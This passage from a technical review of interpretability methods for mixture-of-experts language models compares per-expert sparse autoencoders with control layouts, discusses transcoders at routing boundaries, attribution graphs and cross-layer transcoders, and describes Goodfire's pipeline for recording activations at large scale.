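| Shuffled banks | A random reassignment of experts | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 |

With rank banks, one bank reconstructs the output of the expert the router ranked first, another reconstructs the output of the expert ranked second, and so on. The wide version has as many parameters as NR-SAE, about 369 million, so if NR-SAE does better, the reason can't be that it has more parameters. The narrow version has as many latents available per token as NR-SAE, which rules out the possibility that NR-SAE does better because it chooses among fewer latents.

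The shuffled banks have the same architecture as NR-SAE, but a new random permutation assigns experts to banks for each sequence of text. Bank 76 might serve expert 76 in one sequence and expert 9 in the next. If NR-SAE's advantage came simply from having 128 separate banks, the shuffled version would have it too.

### Results at ten million tokens

Bistras and Johnson trained every layout three times on ten million tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and evaluated them all on the same 250,000 tokens. The table gives the average explained variance.

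| Layout | Reconstruction (SAE) | Prediction (transcoder) |
|---|---|---|
| NR-SAE | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank banks | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank banks | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled banks | 0.387 | 0.118 |

NR-SAE outperforms the controls in both comparisons, and chance variation between training runs is not a plausible explanation, because its worst run beats the best run of every control at the end of training and at two earlier checkpoints. Its lead over the wide rank banks is more than twice as large in prediction as in reconstruction. This makes sense because an SAE's input is the expert's output, which partly identifies the expert that produced it. A transcoder in a rank bank receives only the layer input, so it must also infer which expert's output to predict.

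All eight open banks in the shuffled transcoder receive the same input, and a bank has no way to determine which of the eight experts it has been given. The transcoder's score of 0.118 is therefore weak evidence about whether dividing a dictionary by expert is a good idea.

The shuffled SAE is a fairer test, but lack of data explains much of its low score. A shuffled bank and a narrow rank bank have the same job, which is to reconstruct outputs from all 128 experts with 512 latents. The difference is that every token supplies an example to each rank bank, while a shuffled bank gets an example from only one token in sixteen on average. The narrow rank banks score 0.071 higher, so more than half of NR-SAE's 0.131 lead over the shuffled banks disappears without any information about which expert ran. (Knowing the rank may account for a little of this.)

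That leaves the wide rank banks as the most important control, but they have a weakness too. An expert might rank first on one token and fifth on another, and it presumably writes in much the same directions both times. Each of the eight banks then needs its own copy of the same latents, so in the worst case only 8,192 of the 65,536 latents would be different.

A single pool of 65,536 latents shared by all expert outputs would avoid this. Training it would take a lot of compute, because it would have to process each of a token's eight expert outputs separately. But without it, we can't tell how much of NR-SAE's lead comes from using the expert's identity and how much comes from rank being a poor way to divide a dictionary.

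The wide rank banks also look undertrained. They predict less well than the narrow rank banks despite having sixteen times as many latents, and extra latents shouldn't normally hurt a fully trained dictionary. Ten million tokens came to only 611 training steps. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge that the wide banks might improve with more training or with settings chosen for them.

However, they show no sign of catching up. NR-SAE's lead in reconstruction grew from 0.028 at two million tokens to 0.038 at ten million, and its lead in prediction stayed at about 0.08. This is only weak evidence, because the earlier figures come from partway through the same runs, before the learning rate had come down.

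NR-SAE didn't save training time either. It computes only a sixteenth as many latent activations per token as the wide rank banks, yet training took 1.10 to 1.12 times as much chip time for the SAE and 1.10 to 1.16 times as much for the transcoder. Only the encoding step takes less compute. The optimizer still updates all 369 million parameters at every step, and sorting the expert outputs into 128 groups replaces a few large matrix multiplications with many small ones, which chips handle less efficiently. Bistras and Johnson list these among the likely causes but did not profile the code to confirm them. More specialized code might well fix the slowdown.

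### What the scores leave out

Explained variance here measures each expert's output separately, but the rest of the model only receives the sum. Suppose two banks each miss their target by $(1, 0)$. Their squared errors total 2, but the sum is off by $(2, 0)$, a squared error of 4. If one bank misses by $(1, 0)$ and the other by $(-1, 0)$, the score is the same, but the errors cancel in the sum. We therefore can't infer from a score of 0.518 how well NR-SAE reconstructs the layer's output. Gemma also rescales the sum before passing it on, and it has a shared expert that NR-SAE leaves out.

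Bistras and Johnson did not put the reconstructions back into the model to measure how much worse it predicts text. They did not examine any latents, so we don't know whether a person could interpret them. Both tests are standard for ordinary SAEs, and they matter more than explained variance for anyone who wants to use the dictionary.

They also didn't train a dictionary on the summed output, the option most researchers would otherwise choose. Comparing their figures with those of Zhuo and colleagues wouldn't substitute for that comparison, because Zhuo and colleagues used a different model, about three times as many active latents and 320 times as much training data. The experiment supports dividing a dictionary by expert over dividing it by rank, but it doesn't show that a researcher should prefer per-expert dictionaries to a whole-layer one.

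Bistras and Johnson also report some weaknesses in their procedure. They took the six NR-SAE runs from an earlier experiment and knew the results before they trained the controls. They had also consulted the evaluation tokens while developing the method. Both could favour NR-SAE, though probably not by enough to reverse the ranking. It is less certain that the result holds in other layers and models, and the shape of the experts gives some reason to doubt that it would hold equally in all of them.

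### The head start from narrow experts

An expert's output is a weighted sum of the columns of its last matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, which has one column per hidden neuron. If an expert had only one neuron, its output would always be a multiple of one vector. Knowing that the expert had run would then be enough to identify the line its output lay on, without training anything.

Gemma's experts have 704 neurons each, so each expert's outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the model's 2,816. A bank that serves one expert only has to cover that expert's subspace, while a rank bank has to cover the subspaces of all 128 experts. Bistras and Johnson point out that this may account for part of NR-SAE's lead, but they haven't measured how much.

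The head start depends on how narrow the experts are. The table below gives the ratio for Gemma and for the four models from the first section. The last column is the total width of the routed experts that run on one token.

| Model | Expert width ÷ model width | Combined width of the chosen experts ÷ model width |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.50 | 7.0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 0.38 | about 3.0 |
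| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.25 | 2.0 |

This argument doesn't apply to Mixtral. Jiang and colleagues made each expert's hidden layer wider than the residual stream, so a single expert can write in any direction, and knowing which expert ran doesn't rule any out. Training may still have led the experts to prefer different directions.

In the other models, the ratio gives a rough idea of how much an untrained latent gains from lying in the right subspace. A random direction from that subspace captures on average 1/704 of the squared length of one of Gemma's expert outputs, and a random direction from the whole space captures 1/2,816. An untrained latent in the right subspace therefore captures four times as much in Gemma, about 3.5 times as much in DeepSeek-V3 and twice as much in OLMoE. Training should reduce the difference, because a dictionary that isn't given the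 expert's identity can still learn the directions that experts use.

The last column shows why the argument applies only to separate expert outputs. In Gemma, the eight experts that run on a token have 5,632 neurons in total, twice the model's width, so the sum of their outputs can lie anywhere in the model's space. Adding information about which experts ran to a whole-layer dictionary would not narrow down the summed output in this way for any of the five models.

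Even when the experts' outputs are kept separate, their subspaces must overlap a great deal, because the layer has 128 experts and only four mutually orthogonal subspaces of 704 dimensions fit in Gemma's 2,816 dimensions. *SD-MoE* (2026) proposes a training method to deal with a subspace that different experts' parameters share. If the output matrices of Gemma's experts share a large part of their subspaces, knowing which expert produced an output helps less than the ratio of 0.25 suggests.

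The scores of the narrow rank banks support the same conclusion. Each bank has 512 latents for all 128 experts, or four per expert if the experts shared none. They still reach 88% of NR-SAE's explained variance in reconstruction. Either many experts write in the same directions, or a few directions account for much of what each expert writes.

Researchers could measure how much of NR-SAE's lead comes from the subspaces without training anything new. They would remove the part of each layout's reconstruction of an expert's output that falls outside that expert's subspace. The true output has no such part, so removing it can only reduce the error. If the wide rank banks then matched NR-SAE, the subspaces would account for all of NR-SAE's lead. Training NR-SAE on Mixtral would be a useful second test, because the experts' width couldn't explain a lead there.

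### Banks with a learned router

NR-SAE uses the model's own routing. An older method, the Switch SAE, also divides a dictionary into banks but trains its own router to choose among them. It was designed to reduce the compute needed to train large dictionaries on dense models, which have no routing to reuse.

The router in a Switch SAE is a linear map followed by a softmax, which gives each bank a probability $p_i$. Only the most probable bank opens, and its reconstruction is

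$$\hat a = p_i\,W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big) + b$$

Multiplying by $p_i$ lets the router learn, since a better choice of bank reduces the error. A second loss term penalizes uneven use of the banks, like the term that balances expert use in many MoE models. With 24,576 latents in 32 banks, the encoder computes 768 activations per token instead of 24,576.

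With the same training compute, Switch SAEs reach a lower error than an undivided TopK dictionary. But when both are trained to convergence, a Switch SAE needs more latents in total, and therefore more memory, to reach the same error, although the difference shrinks as the dictionaries grow.

It needs the extra latents because the banks learn some of the same features. If the router sends words for fruit to one bank and words for tools to another, each bank needs its own latent for plural nouns, because both kinds of word can be plural and only one bank is active at a time. Latents that are useful on almost every kind of text would need a copy in every bank.

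Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, tried to reduce this duplication by using several banks at once. Their method, Scale SAE, keeps the $K$ most active latents across all the banks in use, so a bank whose latents are only weakly active may contribute none. It also splits each encoder vector into the average for its bank and the difference from that average, then enlarges the difference by a learned factor to make the latents within a bank more distinct.

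Xu and colleagues count a latent as redundant if its cosine similarity to another latent is above 0.9. On GPT-2, a small dense model from 2019, dictionaries that opened only one bank had many redundant latents, and opening two or more reduced the number considerably. Opening more than two improved reconstruction accuracy only slightly. Enlarging the differences cut the share of redundant latents by a further 50% or more when 16 latents were active. In the abstract, they claim a 99% reduction in redundancy compared with earlier methods, but they don't explain in the main text how they calculated it.

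Xu and colleagues' accuracy results are hard to rely on because the undivided dictionary they compared against was so small. With 32 active latents, Scale SAE had 37% less error than the best alternative. But to equalize computation, they gave the undivided dictionary only 768 latents, which is the width of GPT-2 and far fewer than researchers normally use. In their tests, a Switch SAE with 32 times as many latents failed to beat even this dictionary, which contradicts the earlier finding that Switch SAEs do better for the same compute. Their Switch SAE may have trained badly, since they report that training with a single open bank was unstable.

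In one of their examples, the router opened eight banks for the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, but the banks didn't divide subjects neatly among themselves. The most active latents in bank 0 were for plural nouns, plants, countable nouns and fruits, a mixture of grammar and meaning. Bank 50 contributed two latents for Apple, the technology company, which duplicated each other and were irrelevant to the sentence.

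A learned router can also be easier to interpret than this. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) proposes a dictionary of general latents, each with its own small dictionary that is used only when the general latent is active. For example, a latent for "corgi" is available only if the latent for "dog" is active. The choice of which small dictionaries to use therefore depends on latents that a person can try to describe.

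Nobody has yet compared a learned router with the model's own on the same expert outputs. Bistras and Johnson propose training one over their 128 banks, which would show whether the model's choices are better for this purpose or only avoid the need to train another router. Even if the two did equally well, the model's own router would have an advantage for interpretability, because each bank in NR-SAE describes an actual component that researchers can remove or modify, while the banks in a Switch SAE don't correspond to any part of the model.

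NR-SAE probably has duplicates too. It opens eight banks at once, but each has to reconstruct its own expert's output. If two experts both write a direction for plural nouns, both banks therefore need a latent for it. These copies have some use, because they record which expert wrote the direction, and a whole-layer dictionary loses that information. But a researcher who wanted to find everything the layer writes about a subject might have to search 128 banks and merge the matches. Bistras and Johnson haven't counted the duplicates, though a GPU could compare the decoder vectors of the roughly two billion pairs of latents in seconds.

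## Transcoders for layers that route

A transcoder receives only the MoE layer's input, so it has to reproduce both the router's choice of experts and the experts' computation, unless the model supplies the router's choice. An SAE on the layer's output doesn't have to reproduce either, because its input is already the result of both.

The router also makes the layer harder for a transcoder to imitate. A dense feed-forward layer is continuous, so nearly identical inputs give nearly identical outputs. An MoE layer is continuous only while the router selects the same experts, and its output can jump when the selection changes.

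### The leap at a routing boundary

Suppose a layer has two experts and runs only the one with the higher score. The scores are the two entries of the input, $x_1$ and $x_2$. For simplicity, expert 1 always outputs $(4, 0)$, expert 2 always outputs $(0, 4)$, and the router weight is always 1. The inputs $(1.01, 1.00)$ and $(1.00, 1.01)$ are 0.014 apart, but their outputs are 5.7 apart, 400 times as far.

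A ReLU transcoder is continuous, so it has to pass through all the values in between. It can do this with two latents that respond to the difference $s = x_1 - x_2$:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = (0, 4) + 40\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(s + 0.05) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.05)\big]\,(1, -1)$$

A TopK transcoder with $K = 1$ can use one latent per expert, with encoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and decoder vectors $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$.

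| Input | Layer's output | ReLU transcoder | TopK transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.20, 1.00)$ | $(4, 0)$ | $(4, 0)$ | $(4.8, 0)$ |
| $(1.01, 1.00)$ | $(4, 0)$ | $(2.4, 1.6)$ | $(4.04, 0)$ |
| $(1.00, 1.01)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(1.6, 2.4)$ | $(0, 4.04)$ |
| $(1.00, 1.20)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(0, 4)$ | $(0, 4.8)$ |

The ReLU transcoder is exact except in a strip around the boundary. Larger weights narrow the strip, so the average error can be small if few tokens fall near the boundary. But at the boundary, every continuous function differs from one of the two outputs by at least 2.8.

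The ReLU solution is also hard to interpret. At $s = 1$, the two latents contribute 42 and −38 times the vector $(1, -1)$, which nearly cancel. Both latents stay active on almost every token that goes to expert 1, which works against sparsity.

TopK is itself discontinuous, because one latent replaces another when their responses tie. In the example, the latents swap exactly where the experts do. The output still scales with the activation, so it is 20% too large in the outer rows, though more latents could correct that. In a real layer, this match is harder to achieve because TopK ranks latents while the router ranks experts. When an expert drops out, all the latents that describe its computation should drop out on the same token, but whether a latent is among the top 32 depends on every other latent in the dictionary.

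Leaps in real models are usually smaller than in the example. If a router picks eight experts, an input that crosses a boundary normally swaps the eighth-ranked expert for the ninth, and the eighth has the smallest router weight of those chosen. Zhuo and colleagues found that this weight averages 0.074 at layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a typical leap there would be about 7% of the difference between the two experts' outputs. Leaps could be larger in DeepSeek-V3, where the load-balancing bias affects which experts are chosen but not their weights, so the expert that drops out isn't always the one with the smallest weight.

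Making a latent depend on two conditions at once is probably harder for a transcoder than reproducing the jump in the layer's output when the router switches experts. Suppose a neuron in expert 7 responds to some direction in the input. The layer uses that neuron only if the router also picks expert 7, so a latent that imitates it should activate only when both conditions hold. But a latent has only one encoder vector, which adds up the evidence for both. If each condition normally contributes 1 and the latent activates at 2, an input that contributes 2 for the neuron's direction and nothing for the expert will also activate it.

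### Three ways to handle the router

The simplest design trains one transcoder for the whole layer, from the layer input to the summed output. This transcoder has to learn the routing itself. The shared expert needs no special treatment, because its output is part of the sum. The latents describe how the whole layer maps inputs to outputs, but they don't separate the router's contribution from the experts'. Like the latents of a whole-layer SAE, they also don't show which experts produced the output.

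Another design gives each expert its own transcoder and keeps the model's router:

$$\hat y = \sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,\mathrm{TC}_i(x) + \mathrm{TC}_{\mathrm{shared}}(x)$$

Each transcoder now approximates a single continuous network on the tokens where that network runs, and the real router produces the discontinuities. The shared expert doesn't depend on the router, so an ordinary transcoder works for it. The latents explain what an expert does once the router has picked it, but not why the router picked it.

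Bistras and Johnson's NR-SAE transcoder has this design, but it leaves out the shared expert, which may be a large omission. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) estimates how much each expert's neurons influence the predictions of the same model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, on 23 short prompts. In most layers, the routed experts together accounted for barely half of the layer's influence or less, and the shared expert accounted for the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that their method of measuring influence may partly explain this result.

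The remaining option is a whole-layer transcoder that receives the router's choice as an extra input:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}x + Vm + b\big)$$

Here $m$ has one entry per routed expert, which is 1 if the expert ran and 0 if it didn't. This lets a latent depend on both the input and which experts ran. For example, a latent with a bias of −100 and an entry of +100 in $V$ for expert 7 responds to the input normally when expert 7 runs and stays off otherwise. Other latents can have equal entries in $V$ for every expert and serve the whole layer, which would avoid some of the duplicates that separate banks need. For DeepSeek-V3, $m$ would add 256 entries to the 7,168 of the layer input, so the encoder would grow by less than 4%.

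The target can include the shared expert's output, which latents that ignore $m$ could describe. A researcher who wanted to model the shared expert separately could subtract its output from the target and train another transcoder on that output.

The transcoder might rely too much on $m$. In the two-expert example, it could predict the output perfectly from $m$ alone and ignore $x$. Its latents would then mean "expert 1 ran" and "expert 2 ran", which is accurate but explains nothing. In a real layer, an expert's output varies from token to token, so $m$ can't predict all of it, but some latents might still represent little more than an expert's average output. The router weights also cause a small difficulty because they multiply the experts' outputs, which an additive input can only approximate. There seems to be no published transcoder of this kind, so we don't know how serious either problem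 is.

### Tests on real MoE models

Researchers have trained very few transcoders on MoE models. The NR-SAE transcoder covers one layer and explains 43% of the variance in separate expert outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained whole-layer transcoders at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 32 active latents per token, but they don't report how well these predict the layer's output.

They tested whether the transcoders had merely copied the experts' neurons, counting a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to those of one neuron. Under ordinary training, 15.8% of the latents were copies, and they covered 25.6% of the layer's neurons. When each encoder vector was initialized to a neuron's input direction, the figures rose to 30.7% and 44.0%.

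The layer has 131,584 neurons, and a typical transcoder for a model this size would have 262,144 latents. That is almost exactly two latents per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative. A transcoder this large could in principle copy the whole layer, so Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that it offers much over the neurons themselves. They advise against transcoders with fewer than four latents per neuron, which they say rules out transcoders for MoE models in practice. DeepSeek-V3 would need 2.1 million latents in every layer to meet that minimum.

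We can't tell from their results how much trouble the routing causes. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a copy of a dense layer from Gemma 3 4B, with the same architecture and number of neurons as the original, and only 72.6% of the original neurons reappeared in it. Some of the shortfall would therefore exist without a router, so low coverage doesn't by itself show that the transcoders failed to learn which expert runs when. A better test would be to check how often a latent that copies a neuron is active on tokens where that neuron's expert didn't run. If this happens often, the transcoder hasn't learned the routing.

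A transcoder for gpt-oss-20b that spans several layers may be a third example. PyPI's page for *circuit-tracer*, a software library that traces connections between latents, lists the transcoder but gives no scores. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page offers only Arditi's residual-stream SAEs. The Qwen3 transcoders in circuit-tracer are all for dense models, and nobody seems to have published a transcoder for Qwen3-30B-A3B or OLMoE-1B-7B.

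### Routing in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used transcoders to trace how latents influence each other across a whole prompt. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the model's possible next tokens, and the transcoders' errors. An edge is one node's direct contribution to another, and the edges into a latent add up to its response before the activation function.

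The edges add up only because everything between the latents is linear. The transcoders replace the feed-forward layers, which are nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues make the rest linear by holding the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at the values they had on the prompt. The attention patterns determine how much each token takes from each earlier one.

With a transcoder for each expert, researchers could treat the router in the same way. They would record which experts ran and their router weights, and hold both constant. If latent $s$ belongs to expert $i$, its direct effect on a later latent $t$ for the same token is then

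$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\; g_i(x)\;(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

where $z_s$ is the activation, $d_s$ is the decoder vector of $s$ and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. (This leaves out the rescaling of the stream.) With an activation of 2, a router weight of 0.25 and a dot product of 0.6, the edge is 0.3. On a token where the expert has a weight of 0.5, it is 0.6, and on a token that doesn't go to the expert, it is zero. The dot product is still the same for every input, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' dense models, but it now applies only when the expert runs.

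Such a graph could be fairly compact. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron-based graphs of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the top two routed experts in a layer accounted for more than half of the total influence of that layer's routed experts.

With the routing held constant, the graph would leave out every influence that goes through the router. Suppose an early latent for Java syntax only raises the router's score for a later expert that handles Java. The latent would have no edge to the expert's latents, and the graph would include those latents without showing why the expert ran.

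Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem with attention. In their graph of a model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence. They suspect the word mainly affects where the model attends, which their method doesn't explain.

The gap is easier to fill for routing, because a linear router adds up what earlier latents contribute to each expert's score. Researchers could therefore include the scores as extra nodes. Lasy and colleagues already estimate such effects for the latents just before a layer. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes Li and colleagues' method for tracing a router's input back through earlier parts of the model.

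These extra edges would explain an expert's score, but not how a change in that score affects the output. If removing a latent lowers the score from 2.1 to 1.9, the effect depends on the next expert's score. If that score is 1.8, the original expert still runs, with a slightly smaller router weight. If it is 2.0, the next expert runs instead, and researchers would have to run it to find its output, because a linear edge can't show that.

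*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that how routing is handled matters in practice. It tests integrated gradients, a method that moves an input gradually from a neutral starting point to its real value and adds up the gradients along the way. The attributions should sum to the total change in the output. On some MoE architectures they nearly did when routing was held constant, but a gap remained when the model chose its experts again at each step. Such a gap is expected if the path crosses routing boundaries, because the output can jump there and gradients don't capture jumps. On the study's softmax-routed models, however, neither treatment made the gap small, so holding routing constant doesn't fully solve the problem.

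A whole-layer transcoder would avoid the issue because its latents cover routing along with the rest of the layer's computation. But any output it fails to predict goes into an error node, which has no incoming edges. If routing makes the layer hard to predict, the error would be larger, and this graph would also miss the influence that was missing from the other one. Which graph explains more depends on how well a whole-layer transcoder can predict the layer's output, and nobody has published that figure.

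No one has also shown that the approach works on an open model the size of the largest MoEs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced circuits in dense Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they call this the largest such study on open models.

### The size of a cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer, as usual, but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

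$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

where $z^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. If a model keeps strengthening the same feature over ten layers, one latent can represent all of it, whereas separate transcoders would need ten. This makes the graphs much simpler. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, its top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of moderately difficult tokens, which was better than separate transcoders did.

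The number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. The figures that follow are arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3, because nobody has reported training a cross-layer transcoder on it. A latent in the first of its 58 MoE layers writes to 58 outputs, one in the next layer to 57, and so on, which makes

$$\frac{58\times 59}{2} = 1{,}711$$

decoder blocks. With 131,072 latents per layer and a model width of 7,168, each block has 0.94 billion parameters, so the decoders have about 1.6 trillion in total. That is 2.4 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 itself has. At two bytes per parameter, they would take up 3.2 terabytes. Separate transcoders of the same width would need only 109 billion parameters for all their encoders and decoders.

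This width is modest. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses 131,072 latents per layer for Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller dense model. In DeepSeek-V3, the same width would give each layer only a quarter as many latents as neurons. Following Shabalin and Piotrowski's advice would take sixteen times as many latents and about 26 trillion decoder parameters.

The transcoder has so many parameters because each latent has 29.5 decoder vectors on average. The total of 7.6 million latents is manageable, since Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Letting each latent write only to its own layer and the next four would reduce the 1,711 decoder blocks to 280 and the decoder parameters to 263 billion. But a feature that spans more than five layers would then need several latents again.

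Routing also makes a cross-layer transcoder's long-distance connections less plausible. A latent that reads at layer 3 adds the same direction to the output of layer 40 regardless of which experts run there. If different experts would turn the same feature into different outputs, the transcoder needs more latents at layer 40 to correct the result. Even in dense models, these connections may not reflect what the model does. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in the layer it reads from. They call this finding preliminary, and a latent can be useful without resembling a neuron.

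### Mixture of Decoders

A transcoder with 32 active latents can only output combinations of 32 directions on any one token, which limits how accurately it can imitate a layer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, proposed an alternative called a Mixture of Decoders. It computes a full set of hidden neurons $h$, as many as the original layer has, and makes the choice of what to do with them sparse:

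$$\hat y = \sum_{n} a_n\, W_n^{\top} h, \qquad a = \mathrm{TopK}(G^{\top}x)$$

Each $W_n$ is a whole matrix that maps the hidden neurons to the output, and a learned gate $G$ picks a few of these matrices for each token. The design resembles an MoE layer with tens of thousands of tiny experts that share their hidden neurons.

For Llama-3.2-3B, Oldfield and colleagues used 86,015 matrices, which would be impossible to store in full because they would need about 2.2 trillion parameters for one layer. They instead built each $W_n$ by rescaling the output dimensions of one shared matrix $D$ with a separate vector of factors $c_n$, so that $W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$. Each matrix then requires storing only one additional vector, but still has the same rank as $D$ if none of its factors is zero. The whole replacement has 604 million parameters, as many as the transcoder they compared it with.

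On four dense models with up to 3 billion parameters, the Mixture of Decoders was more accurate than transcoders at every level of sparsity tested. It performed about as well as transcoders on 34 tests of whether units correspond to recognisable concepts and can steer the model.

The design that provides this accuracy also makes circuit tracing harder. An active transcoder latent always writes the same direction, whereas an active unit here applies a matrix to thousands of dense hidden neurons, so what it writes differs from token to token. Researchers can describe when the unit is active, but they can't reduce its effect on a later unit to a single dot product.

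Oldfield and colleagues didn't test Mixture of Decoders on any MoE models. Its gate can switch abruptly between matrices, much as a router switches between experts, which should help at routing boundaries. However, the design keeps all the hidden neurons of the original layer active, so applying it to a whole DeepSeek-V3 layer would require computing every expert's neurons on every token. Using a separate Mixture of Decoders for each expert, and keeping the model's own router, would require only the neurons of the experts that run.

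## Collecting and storing activations from models spread over many GPUs

Researchers train all of these dictionaries on recorded activations. Zhuo and colleagues, and Bistras and Johnson, studied models with roughly 30 billion parameters, which fit on one large GPU. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB even at one byte each. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so developers have to split the model across at least nine of them, and the vector a researcher wants may be in pieces on several.

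### Splitting a layer across GPUs

Developers split MoE layers across GPUs in two main ways. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every matrix. With eight GPUs, each would hold 256 of the 2,048 hidden neurons in every DeepSeek-V3 expert and calculate what those neurons add to the output. The GPUs then sum their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce, which gives each GPU a copy of the total.

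Expert parallelism places whole experts on different GPUs. Suppose GPU A holds experts 1 and 3 of the toy layer from the first section, GPU B holds experts 2 and 4, and both have a copy of the shared expert. GPU A is processing the token with $x = (1, 2)$, for which the router picks experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

1. GPU A sends $(1, 2)$ to GPU B, because expert 2 is there.
2. GPU A runs expert 1, which outputs $(4, 0)$, and the shared expert, which outputs $(0, 2)$. GPU B runs expert 2, which outputs $(0, 4)$.
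3. GPU B multiplies its result by the router weight and sends back $(0, 1)$.
4. GPU A adds up $(3, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ to get $(3, 3)$. It adds this to the residual stream, which becomes $(4, 5)$.

In a real model, all the GPUs do this at once for thousands of tokens. If a developer spread DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts over 32 GPUs and the router chose at random, the eight experts for one token would be on about seven GPUs. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication code for this exchange and, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, hid most of the delay during training by having the GPUs do other calculations while the data moved.

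After the last step, GPU A holds the complete residual stream for the token, as it would in a dense model. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU has a copy. So recording the residual stream only requires copying one vector from one GPU, however complicated the layer is. The separate expert outputs, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, exist only briefly and on different machines.

### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

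In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which describes how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model. The description is unusually detailed, but nobody outside Goodfire seems to have checked the figures.

Goodfire wanted to collect residual stream activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. It says tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful SAE on a small model, but that a model this large needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. Collecting the activations at 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a naive speed, would take almost a year.

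To go faster, Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server. Inference servers run language models for many users at once and keep the GPUs as busy as possible. Goodfire chose SGLang over vLLM, the other widely used server, because it expected SGLang to need fewer code changes.

Goodfire also avoided generating text during collection. Generation is slow because each new token depends on the previous one, so the model must produce them one at a time, and the GPUs spend most of their time fetching data from memory. When the text already exists, the model can process all its tokens together in a step called prefill, which makes much better use of the GPUs. Goodfire therefore prepared the text in advance, including the model's own answers, and ran only prefill. This also let it do without CUDA graphs, pre-recorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up generation and make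 it hard to add code that records activations only some of the time.

Goodfire split the model across eight GPUs with tensor parallelism. It recorded the residual stream just after the layer added its feed-forward output. By then the GPUs had combined their partial results, so Goodfire didn't have to join fragments. Every GPU held the same vector at that point, so recording on all eight would have produced eight copies.

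Each activation then takes the following route to disk:

1. During the forward pass, the GPU copies the activations to a staging buffer in its own memory. This is fast because the data doesn't leave the GPU, and Goodfire reserves the memory in advance.
2. The program adds a small record to a queue. It says where the copy is and which tokens it came from, and includes a signal that shows when the copy is complete. The model can then continue with the next batch.
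3. A separate thread on the CPU waits for the signal and copies the activations to a reserved area of ordinary memory. Goodfire locks this area in place so that the transfer can run in the background.
4. Another thread sorts the activations by sequence, labels them, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The sorting in the last step is necessary because inference servers rearrange text for speed. If one sequence has three tokens and another has five, SGLang joins them into a single block of eight rows, and the writing thread has to separate rows 1–3 from rows 4–8. SGLang also splits long documents. If each part holds up to 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token document arrives in three parts, and row 100 of the second part is token 4,196 of the document. Some of SGLang's internal fields also mean different things in prefill and generation. A sorting mistake would attach activations to the wrong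 tokens. The SAE might still train normally, but the example passages for each latent would be wrong.

Goodfire reports processing 14,000 tokens a second on a node of eight GPUs while recording activations. Ten nodes therefore process 3 billion tokens in about six hours, whereas Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would take close to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations take up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. At DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168, an uncompressed vector of 16-bit numbers would take 14.3 KB, so compression would have saved about a quarter. Goodfire doesn't say whether the compression loses any information.

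Six hours on 80 GPUs is 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $960 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its H800 GPUs. Goodfire doesn't name its GPUs, so the real cost could be a few times higher, but it would still be small for a company. The figure leaves out the cost of generating the model's answers, which is the slow part and which Goodfire did beforehand. Goodfire doesn't report how many of the 3 billion tokens the model generated.

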